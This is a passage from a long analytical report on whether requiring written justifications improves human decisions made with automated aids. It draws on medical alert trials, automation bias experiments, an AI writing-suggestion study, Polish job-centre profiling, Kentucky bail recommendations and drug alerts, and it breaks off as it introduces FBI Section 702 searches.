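*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviewed research up to September 2019 and found 17 studies. Only two of them, the Chicago pilot and the 2016 trial, tested written justifications, and both were by the same team.

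Members of that team then ran a larger trial on the care of older patients, with 371 clinicians at 60 practices in the Chicago area (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024, *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*). The alerts covered three kinds of unnecessary care. The first was the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in men aged 76 or over. The second was urine testing in women aged 65 or over with no specific symptoms, which leads to needless antibiotics. The third was treating diabetes too aggressively in patients aged 75 or over, which can push blood sugar dangerously low. The alerts described the harms and stated what most colleagues did or what the guidelines recommended. For the two tests, they also prompted clinicians to enter a reason, which went into the patient's record under the heading "Testing Justification". The comparison group received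 only a short online course.

| Care the alert discouraged | Reason required? | Effect after 18 months, per 100 patients a year (95% interval) | A year after the alerts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests | Yes | −8.7 (−10.2 to −7.1) | Testing rose again |
| Urine tests | Yes | −5.5 (−7.0 to −3.6) | Still lower than in the comparison group |
| Diabetes overtreatment | No | −1.4 (−2.9 to −0.03) | No difference |

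The last column comes from HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), a news report on the team's follow-up. The effect was much smaller where the alert did not ask for a reason, as one would expect if the justification mattered. But changing a patient's long-standing treatment is harder than not ordering a test, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

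PSA testing stayed about level among doctors with the alert but rose by 8.2 per 100 men among those with only the course, so the result is not really a reduction. The practices with the alert also started from a higher rate, because of chance and a minor error in the randomisation, although the analysis adjusted for this.

For urine tests, the rule may have changed the records used to measure its effect. Persell and colleagues counted a urine test as unjustified if the record had no code for a relevant symptom. A doctor who responded to the alert by entering a symptom code and ordering the test anyway would therefore lower the rate just as much as one who stopped testing. They acknowledged that they could not fully separate overtesting from poor documentation. Better coding may also explain why the improvement outlasted the alerts, because a habit of entering codes could persist as easily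 as a habit of testing less. The PSA count is harder to improve through paperwork, and the effect on it faded.

The trial found no increase in emergency visits for urinary infections. The one sign of harm came from the diabetes alert, which did not require doctors to give a reason. Among patients who had previously been overtreated, dangerously poor control of blood sugar became more common, by about one patient in 200.

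*Examining primary care physician rationale for not following geriatric choosing wisely recommendations* reports interviews with doctors whose overuse was above the median. They overtested even though they already knew what the guidelines recommended. One said he would tell an older man about the PSA guidelines "and see what his response was". If the patient's wishes sway the decision, having to explain the test to colleagues as well gives the doctor some reason not to order it.

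### Opioids and a machine-made risk score

Another trial tested justification prompts for opioid painkillers with 525 clinicians at 48 practices in three American health systems. Some practices received the prompt, some monthly emails comparing doctors with their peers, some both and some neither. UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, highlights that doctors due to receive the emails were less likely to prescribe an opioid even before the first one arrived. Kraemer, who led the study, thought that knowing about the coming comparison could have been enough. An evaluation that began with the first email would have missed this difference.

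*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial at UPMC, in which a machine-learning model calculates each eligible patient's risk of an opioid overdose every week. If the risk is above a threshold, a doctor who starts an opioid, orders a high dose or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, must either type a short reason or dismiss the prompt. The protocol mentions no automatic sentence to show that no reason was given. If the doctor types a reason, the prompt stays off for three months.

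The researchers randomly assigned 181 practices to usual care, to a flag showing that the patient was at high risk, or to the flag with the prompts. Comparing the first two groups will test whether the model's warning is enough by itself. The effect of asking for justifications will be harder to isolate, because the third group also receives a prompt to prescribe naloxone, which reverses overdoses. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that the full package would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%, but the share without a high opioid dose only from 90% to 92.7%. Most of any measured benefit could therefore come from the naloxone prompt, which asks for no justification. The team enrolled the main group of 798 patients between March and May 2025 and expects results by mid-2027.

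## Laboratory tests of accountability with automated aids

When a doctor ignores a computer's warning about opioids, it may be impossible to say whether the warning was right. Laboratory researchers program the aid's mistakes themselves, so they know which prompts are wrong and can count how often people follow them. They can then compare people who expect to explain themselves with people who do not. In this research, accountability means expecting to have to justify a judgement to someone who may evaluate it. People usually justify themselves in an interview after the task, so most of these experiments resemble an after-action rule more closely than the doctors' prompt did.

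### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong prompt (a commission error) or to miss a problem that the aid did not flag (an omission error).

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that measured both. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when the needle on any of four gauges entered a red zone. The eight flights contained 100 map and gauge events. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

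By design, the aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the map or gauges would have shown that each one was wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

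Students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much trust in the aid does not explain these errors.

Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. A good rule would recover those six without giving up any of the 11. Counting how often people disagree with an aid therefore cannot show whether a rule has improved their decisions.

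Most justification rules cover only errors of commission. A student who presses the wrong button on the aid's instructions could be required to explain that action on a form, but overlooking a gauge involves no action that would prompt one. Similarly, a detective may have to justify running a face recognition search, but not failing to consider a suspect whom the software left off its list.

### Students who expected to explain themselves

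Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability on a similar task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Before the flights, they told students they would have to justify one of four things afterwards: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed of response or how well they tracked the target. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds than students with nothing to justify. Having to justify speed or tracking did not have this benefit.

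People seem to put their effort into whatever they expect to be questioned about. A rule that asks a detective only for a case number and an offence code may therefore lead to accurate case numbers without more care in judging the match. In the simulator, students who had to answer for accuracy could easily improve it by checking the gauges, which were always right, but a detective with a list of possible matches has no such instrument.

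Accountability may matter most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. Each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating in a larger group.

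Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability with automation and noted that nobody knew how long the effects last. The simulator sessions lasted about an hour, but a police officer may work under the same rule for years.

### Pilots who did not respond

The results were less encouraging when the same team studied professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues noted in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that flight computers were already calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. In a study published in 1998, pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. The researchers made some of the pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance.

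However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Two years earlier, the same team had found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*).

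A rule may work only if operators take the duty seriously, which a form can't guarantee. But the researchers could not randomly assign how accountable pilots felt, and they looked for a link between that feeling and checking instruments only after the main comparison had found no effect. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so the feeling may not cause the checking. Professional pilots also know that their airline and the regulator will examine serious mistakes, so the experimenters' instructions may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

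The same study also found that when the pilots described their decisions, they were likely to remember seeing indications that they would have expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for any rule that collects reasons afterwards, because a pilot could honestly write a detailed justification that was false. A reviewer would need a record of what the instruments had shown to catch this. For an AI system, this means storing what was on the operator's screen as well as the operator's account of it.

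Experiments can also confuse the effect of explaining oneself with the effect of being observed, which the body camera trials help to separate. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, reports an experiment Wilkins ran in which 40 people played a simulation and could share resources with a software agent. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The accountable group shared more, but this could be because they knew someone was watching. The combined score of player and agent did not differ significantly between the groups, and the accountable players did not feel significantly better prepared to justify their decisions.

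### When accountability improves judgement

Research on accountability between people offers some explanations for these mixed results. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on a wide range of judgements and choices. They concluded that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to justify how they reached the decision.

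The audience's views matter because the easiest way to satisfy an audience is to agree with it. An operator who doesn't know those views has to anticipate objections from either side, and so looks harder at the evidence. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated advertising meeting with professional staff from several agencies. Those who were accountable did not always emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead favour what was acceptable to the people they answered to.

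Wilkins pointed out that people at work usually know who will judge them. A police officer soon learns what a sergeant accepts. The doctors in the antibiotic trial also knew what their colleagues were supposed to think, because the prompt summarised the guideline, and they still prescribed far fewer unnecessary antibiotics. That trial was meant to make doctors follow a settled standard, and knowing the reader's view helps with that. When a decision has no settled answer, such as whether a blurred photograph justifies a face recognition search, knowing the reader's view may mainly teach operators what to write.

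Timing matters because people tend to defend a position once they have committed to it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said that most kinds of accountability do not improve judgement, and called the useful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

An after-action rule can still count as predecisional if officers think ahead to the report before they search. Once they have written it, though, they have a position to defend. For example, a detective might write on Monday that a face recognition match is convincing, then hear from a witness on Thursday that the suspect was elsewhere. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people more defensive and more committed to a failing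 course of action. They also cite evidence that it can make people avoid risk and ambiguity rather indiscriminately, which could cause chilling.

The advice to judge people on how they decided is more contested. Process accountability makes an intelligence analyst answer for the quality of their reasoning, while outcome accountability makes them answer for whether their prediction came true. Process accountability avoids punishing people for bad luck, but Tetlock and Mellers noted the concern that it can "ossify into bureaucratic rituals" meant to satisfy outside critics. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a later study of forecasters, found that a mixture of the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone. The accountable students in the simulator also made fewer errors, although they had to answer for their results. If nobody compares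 a justification form with what happened next, the form creates only process accountability.

Occasionally requiring people to justify their judgements may have little effect. In two experiments, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) required participants to do so on randomly selected trials. Participants were less confident on those trials, but their judgements were no more accurate and they reached them in the same way. The researchers acknowledged that their version of accountability may have been too weak. Still, the result suggests that an operator who expresses more doubt is not necessarily judging better.

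### Explaining why you accepted an AI's advice

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested milder measures than requiring a written justification. Participants chose job applicants with the help of AI recommendations shown on a dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those who learned about possible errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but those who learned about their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. A policy that only states that the operator remains responsible may therefore change little.

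In contrast, requiring a written reason had a large effect in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), an experiment run as part of an American university course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 then generated eight suggestions for improving each draft. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the suggestions sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure.

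All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned some to accept or reject each suggestion, and others to do the same and write a brief reason for every decision.

| | Accept or reject only | Accept or reject with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 65 | 64 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
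| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The students who wrote reasons accepted fewer of all four kinds of flawed suggestion. They accepted slightly more sound suggestions, which could be chance, but there was no sign that writing reasons put them off good advice. The share who accepted everything was half as large among these students, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

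Fear of review cannot explain much of the effect, because the work was anonymous and ungraded, although students knew that a class discussion would follow. The term p·j·s in the simple model of an operator's decision was therefore close to zero. Requiring more clicks also made little difference. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions with one choice, and 32% did so, almost the same share as accepted all eight when they had to decide on each one separately.

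The effect could still come from the extra time, or from a hint that something was wrong with the suggestions. Tao and colleagues thought a hint alone was an unlikely explanation, because suspicious students should also have rejected more of the sound suggestions. They proposed a test in which some students would spend the same time writing something unrelated to the decision. Until someone runs that test, we can't tell whether a compulsory pause would work as well as requiring a reason.

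Many of the written reasons were poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often gave vague approval, such as "it's reasonable", and some pasted the same few words into several boxes. The rule still reduced errors, so stock wording in a file does not prove that a rule has failed.

Some students also made good decisions for bad reasons. Among those who rejected the invented theory, 24 wrote that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 questioned whether it was true. The others might well have accepted a fabricated source that supported their argument. A teacher could see this weakness by reading the reasons, but not from a tally of accepted and rejected suggestions.

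The time such a rule takes to prevent one bad decision depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Outside the group that accepted everything, writing reasons added about 176 seconds for eight suggestions, or 22 seconds each. The rule prevented about one acceptance for every four flawed suggestions. With half the suggestions flawed, as in the experiment, students would have to justify about eight decisions to avoid one bad one, which takes three minutes. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed, they would have to justify about 83, which takes half an hour. Even this estimate assumes that people stay just as alert when mistakes are rare, which is doubtful.

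Other ways of making people pause have been less successful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with AI advice. The researchers tested a constant warning, highlights on words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the AI only when it was right. In another study in the review, explanations from the AI made people more likely to accept its answers, including wrong ones. Having the system explain its answers may therefore be a poor substitute for having users write their own reasons.

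The wording of a prompt may matter less than having one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that made people question an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Few differences in overreliance between the groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Answering to others can increase reliance

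An operator who expects criticism may also follow the algorithm because its advice is easy to defend. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tested this by asking people to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, while others would report it on a business loan application, where someone else would see it. Each person made a first estimate, received advice from either a human estate agent or an algorithm, and then gave a final estimate.

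The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice. The usual formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first estimates $300,000, receives advice of $340,000 and settles on $330,000 gives the advice a weight of 30,000/40,000 = 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice gives it a weight of zero.

When people did not know how accurate the adviser was, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues attributed this to the algorithm's reputation for objectivity. In another experiment, people whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate.

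Information about errors weakened the algorithm's advantage. People who learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate relied more on the human adviser in both situations, and more on the algorithm when deciding whether to sell. For the loan application, their reliance on the algorithm increased much less. People who expect scrutiny may look harder at an algorithm's known failures.

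None of the participants had to write a justification, and the two situations differed in more than accountability. For instance, a loan applicant gains from a high valuation, while a seller who sets the price too high may not find a buyer. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about justification rules. It does suggest that a justification form should show the system's error rate beside the box where users enter their reason.

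Accountability does not always affect how people choose between systems. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer had 468 people choose between AI systems that were more accurate and ones that were easier to understand. Having to justify the choice made no difference, although one might expect it to make people prefer a system they could explain.

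In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in their experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants. In a separate experiment with 904 people, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this tendency, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them more alert to it. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up to test whether randomly assigning people to be accountable before they decide reduces this bias.

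The danger is greatest if a form lets the operator cite the system as the reason. "The software returned a match" takes seconds to write, and a reviewer can confirm it is true without learning whether anyone checked the match. Tao's students had to explain acceptances as well as rejections, so agreeing with the AI did not save them any writing. Officials who follow a risk score often don't have to write anything, because many rules require reasons only from those who depart from it.

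## Explaining a departure from an algorithm's advice

A small calculation shows how far a rule that demands reasons only for an override can tilt decisions towards the algorithm. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability q that the algorithm is wrong about the case in hand, and that deciding the case correctly is worth B to them. Overriding costs them c₁ in effort and risk, and following costs them c₂. They override when

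B·q − c₁ > B·(1 − q) − c₂

which rearranges to

q > ½ + (c₁ − c₂) / 2B

With invented values of B = 10, c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 0, the official overrides the algorithm only when more than 70% sure that it is wrong. Someone who is 65% sure follows it even though they think it is probably wrong. If both choices required an equally demanding explanation, c₁ and c₂ would be equal and the threshold would return to 50%. The threshold depends only on the difference between c₁ and c₂, so making the form equally longer for both choices would take more time but would not change the threshold.

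The size of that difference varies enormously in practice, as Polish job centres, Kentucky's bail courts and hospital prescribing systems show.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's public employment offices began using a computer score to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe a 24-item questionnaire. The software filled in eight items, such as age, education and time out of work, from existing records. A counsellor asked about the rest in an interview and ticked answers from a fixed list, which the unemployed person did not see. Each answer carried points, and the total determined the profile.

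The profile decided what help a person could get. According to Niklas, who studied the system, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third, who supposedly had the least "employment potential", lost access to nearly all training and job programmes. They could not appeal, so in practice only the counsellor could correct a mistake.

To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification into the system. A message warned that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system", and the labour ministry could inspect them. According to the ministry's 2015 figures, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, counsellors changed 0.58% of results, and 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, so 0.58% is one or two changes per caseload.

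Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to the justification itself, which took time and could expose the counsellor to a ministerial check. Staff in one understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. Nationally, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to cover, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Spending two minutes typing a justification would have made the average interview nearly 40% longer.

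Counsellors may also have had little to gain from correcting a profile. The same reform paid extra money to offices with better results, which managers could share out as bonuses. This encouraged staff to help the people most likely to find work. Moving someone with poor prospects out of the third profile would not have improved an office's results.

The override count also misses cases where counsellors influenced the profile through how they recorded answers. The listed options often didn't fit. There was none for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. Ticking a different answer required no justification and did not count as a change of profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* likewise describes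 results that staff might adjust to suit what the unemployed person expected. Counsellors therefore settled more than 0.58% of outcomes, but the exact share is unknown.

AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of job centres called the profiling system useless and 80% wanted it changed. Anyone judging the system by its override log would have thought the counsellors were satisfied with it. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not a ministry, had to decide what data the profiling could use. The ruling led the government to drop the system in 2019, which GISWatch presents as a successful human rights intervention.

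### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky has scored defendants for risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. By early 2011, a court officer was adding up points for each new defendant, mostly based on criminal history, and phoning a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer told the judge whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge then decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to pay to leave jail.

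House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, added a recommendation that judges release people at low or moderate risk without money bail. Judges could still impose money bail on them by giving a reason, but Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The law professor Megan Stevenson was the first to study the change, using an interrupted time series. The share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, The Intercept (2020) reports, and rose more among people at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The share of people who left jail also rose by less than 13 points, because some of those released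 without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone free.

Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges heard the same risk levels before and after the law, and no recommendation applied to high-risk defendants, who could therefore serve as a comparison group. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half.

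Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is almost the same risk as someone with 14, but only the first got the lenient recommendation. The label also changed to "high risk" at 14 points, so Albright subtracted the gap that existed before the law. With invented numbers, if judges released 13-point defendants without bail 10 percentage points more often than 14-point defendants before June 2011, and 25 percentage points more often afterwards, the estimated effect of the recommendation would be 15 percentage points. This method also gave an increase of about half. Both estimates use less than three months of data from before the law, because the scoring method changed in March 2011.

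New information cannot explain the rise, since judges already knew the scores. Albright argues that the recommendation gave them cover. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct) × blame for it > P(detention) × cost of detention

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge counts the resulting public blame as a loss of 8. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.8 from blame and 0.5 from jailing, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, and this halves the blame to 4, the expected loss from blame falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant without payment.

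The requirement to give a reason took effect on the same day as the recommendation, so the study can't separate their effects. The recommendation probably mattered more, by giving judges cover, because giving a reason took so little effort. The weak requirement also let judges ignore the advice, and they often did. Before the law, 32% of all defendants got bail without payment. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, so at most 36% of that group could have got it. Adding the 15 to 20 points by which the raw rate jumped gives at most 56%. Judges therefore still set money bail in at least 44% of the cases where the law recommended against it, compared with a departure rate of 0.58% in Poland.

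Departures affected defendants unevenly. Among defendants with identical scores, Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants, and the racial gap in release without bail widened. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, since those in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. These judges may have felt that it gave them less political protection. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a similar result from sentencing, where a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge departed from the algorithm's advice.

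Comparing override rates by judge and by race at the same score revealed this pattern, and that analysis requires no written reasons. A file of reasons such as "flight risk" could not have revealed it, because that phrase applies to nearly any defendant, much as "furtive movements" applied to nearly anyone on a New York street.

The return to old habits is harder to interpret. Albright's data end in June 2013, when Kentucky changed its scoring method, so a new tool could explain some of the later decline. But having to give a reason that takes two seconds to say would have done little to slow that decline.

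### Drug alerts in hospitals

Doctors who prescribe by computer see warnings that a drug may interact with another, duplicate it or trigger an allergy. They dismiss these warnings very often, and must often choose a reason from a menu to do so.

| Setting | What a departure required | Share of advice not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Typed reason, logged and open to ministry inspection | 0.58% |
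| Kentucky bail, low and moderate risk | A few words by phone | At least 44% (estimate from Albright's figures) |
| Drug interaction alerts, 36 Boston-area practices | Reason from a menu | 60.2% |
| All medication alerts, two Saudi hospitals | Menu, with "no reason" as an option | 95.2% |

The Boston figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), and the Saudi figure from *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022). The ranking fits the idea that people depart from advice less often when explaining takes more effort, but the four systems gave very different advice, so the table can't be treated as an experiment. Following the advice also took different amounts of work. A Polish counsellor followed the computer by doing nothing. A doctor has already picked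 a drug when the alert appears, so following it means cancelling the order and finding something else. Dismissing the alert takes only a click or two, so overriding is easier even though it is the only choice that requires a reason.

Slight and colleagues checked whether the reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were true. They drew eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) medically appropriate. For those 338, they read the patient's record to see whether the doctor had done what the chosen reason implied.

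| Reason the doctor chose | Overrides checked | Record bore it out |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 35.5% |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 60.0% |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 80.8% |

The two least reliable reasons were promises. A doctor may have sincerely promised to order a blood test and then forgotten. The researchers picked the doctors with the most overrides, so typical doctors may have done better. Software could catch broken promises without a human reviewer by sending a reminder when the time limit for a test ran out. The study's criteria set a limit for each test, such as three weeks for the blood-clotting test.

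Doctors who chose "other" were supposed to explain in free text, but they did so in only 18 of 98 cases. The researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the other 80.

At the Saudi hospitals, the recorded reasons contained almost no information. The most common choice among 4.2 million overrides was "Physician Approved Override" (43%), which only restates that a doctor overrode the alert. The second most common was "No Overridden Reason Selected" (38%). Doctors typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

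This is box-ticking, but most of the decisions behind it were sound. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overridden alerts and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. Many alerts were a nuisance. A doctor who made up a 9-milligram dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from tablets of different strengths could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs. On the wards, there were 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. The danger was in overriding rarer alerts. Reviewers judged only 23 of 37 overrides of drug allergy alerts appropriate, and 16 of 37 in the category for newly recorded allergies.

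Doctors who override nearly every alert can stop distinguishing between them. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study of 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, doctors overrode 98.9% of all alerts and 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions. The most common reason they gave was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", a promise like the ones that failed in Boston.

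The antibiotic prompt interrupted doctors in the same way and did change their prescribing. But the drug alert menus required less writing and appeared far more often, so doctors had good reason to click through them.

### Two readings of a low override rate

Officials may rarely override an algorithm because its advice is good or because explaining a disagreement is too burdensome. The override rate doesn't show which. Suppose job centres score 1,000 people and counsellors correct six wrong scores. The override rate is 0.6% whether those six were the only errors or there were 100, but in the second case 94 people remain in the wrong profile.

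The Polish evidence favours the second reading. A tool is unlikely to have been right more than 99% of the time if 44% of the offices using it called it useless. However, opinions about a tool are weak evidence of its accuracy, and some counsellors did not need to override it because they could adjust the answers first.

The best evidence would come from asking officials for their own judgement before they see the score. If counsellors privately disagreed with the computer in 15% of cases but overrode it in only 0.58%, something other than agreement was keeping them from overriding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for judgements first as a remedy for rubber-stamping, and researchers could also use the stored judgements to measure disagreement. Officials might try to match the score, but they would have to guess it.

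A department could also require a typed reason for overrides in some offices, chosen at random, and only a single click in others, while everyone used the same score. If the single-click offices overrode the score more often, requiring a typed reason would have deterred overrides. The extra overrides might be mistakes, so to learn whether the deterrent did harm, researchers would also need to compare outcomes or plant cases with a known right answer, as in the flight simulator experiments.

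Outcomes are hard to observe because the decision often prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail will never learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released, and a job centre can't see how someone in the third profile would have done with training they didn't get. Researchers can partly get around this when cases reach officials more or less at random, because a lenient official's results give some idea of what would have happened if a strict official had been more lenient.

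Analysts could look for workarounds in the scores. If counsellors were adjusting answers to get people into a better profile, an unusual number of scores would sit just on the favourable side of the cut-off. This bunching would come from the questions that counsellors filled in, not from the eight automatic items.

More overrides are not always better. *Man and machine* cites 2025 research in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm, so the rest matched it or did worse. Requiring a long explanation for every override would discourage the good judges along with the others. A department could instead track the results of each person's overrides and ask for longer explanations only from those with poor records.

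### Asking for reasons on both sides

The obvious correction is to make people explain agreement as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting a reason for either choice and auditing a sample of agreements. The classroom experiment by Tao and colleagues is the closest test, but no group had to justify only its rejections, so it can't show the effect of a one-sided rule. The model above predicts that students under such a rule would have accepted more suggestions, both sound and flawed.

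Commercial software often makes accepting advice easier than departing from it, even when no rule does. Tao and colleagues point out that AI writing assistants typically list many revisions and then offer to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the revisions takes a separate judgement and action for each. By contrast, some university teachers in Australia require students to keep a "decision log", justifying in 50 to 75 words what they did with each piece of AI output.

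Scrutiny can make people less willing to follow an algorithm. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an online experiment, participants who had reason to care how others would see them, although no money depended on it, followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others and performed worse. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, but when they kept their own answers instead, they were right only about 25% of the time. Relying on a machine can look like a weakness in a person whose skill is on display, whereas a Kentucky judge could justify it by pointing to the legislature. The effect of review probably depends on whether the reviewer would think worse of an unnecessary override or of uncritical agreement.

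Explaining every decision also takes time that many offices don't have. A Polish counsellor who saw 65 people a day and spent two minutes on each explanation would have written for more than two hours, and would soon have started pasting in the same sentence. Asking for reasons in one randomly chosen case in 20, whatever the decision, would mean three or four entries a day, or about seven minutes. The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that such occasional demands may not improve judgement by themselves, but the answers would still give an auditor a sample of people's reasons for agreeing with the algorithm, which the Polish log never contained.

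## FBI searches of Americans' communications

FBI employees must type a reason each time they search a particular store of intercepted messages for an American, unlike the Polish counsellors, who had to give one only when they disagreed with the computer. Since 2019 the bureau has changed what employees must write, when they must write it and who reads it, while the kind of search has stayed the same. Lawyers from outside the bureau checked samples of the searches throughout. We can therefore compare several versions of a justification rule within one organisation, whereas most of the earlier evidence compares a rule with no rule.

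The messages come from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person, and it requires American phone and internet companies to help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for collecting and searching the material every year. The government may not target Americans, but if an American emails a foreign target, the email ends up in the database too. The FBI receives only material from targets connected to its own full national security investigations, which were about 3% of all targets in 2025.

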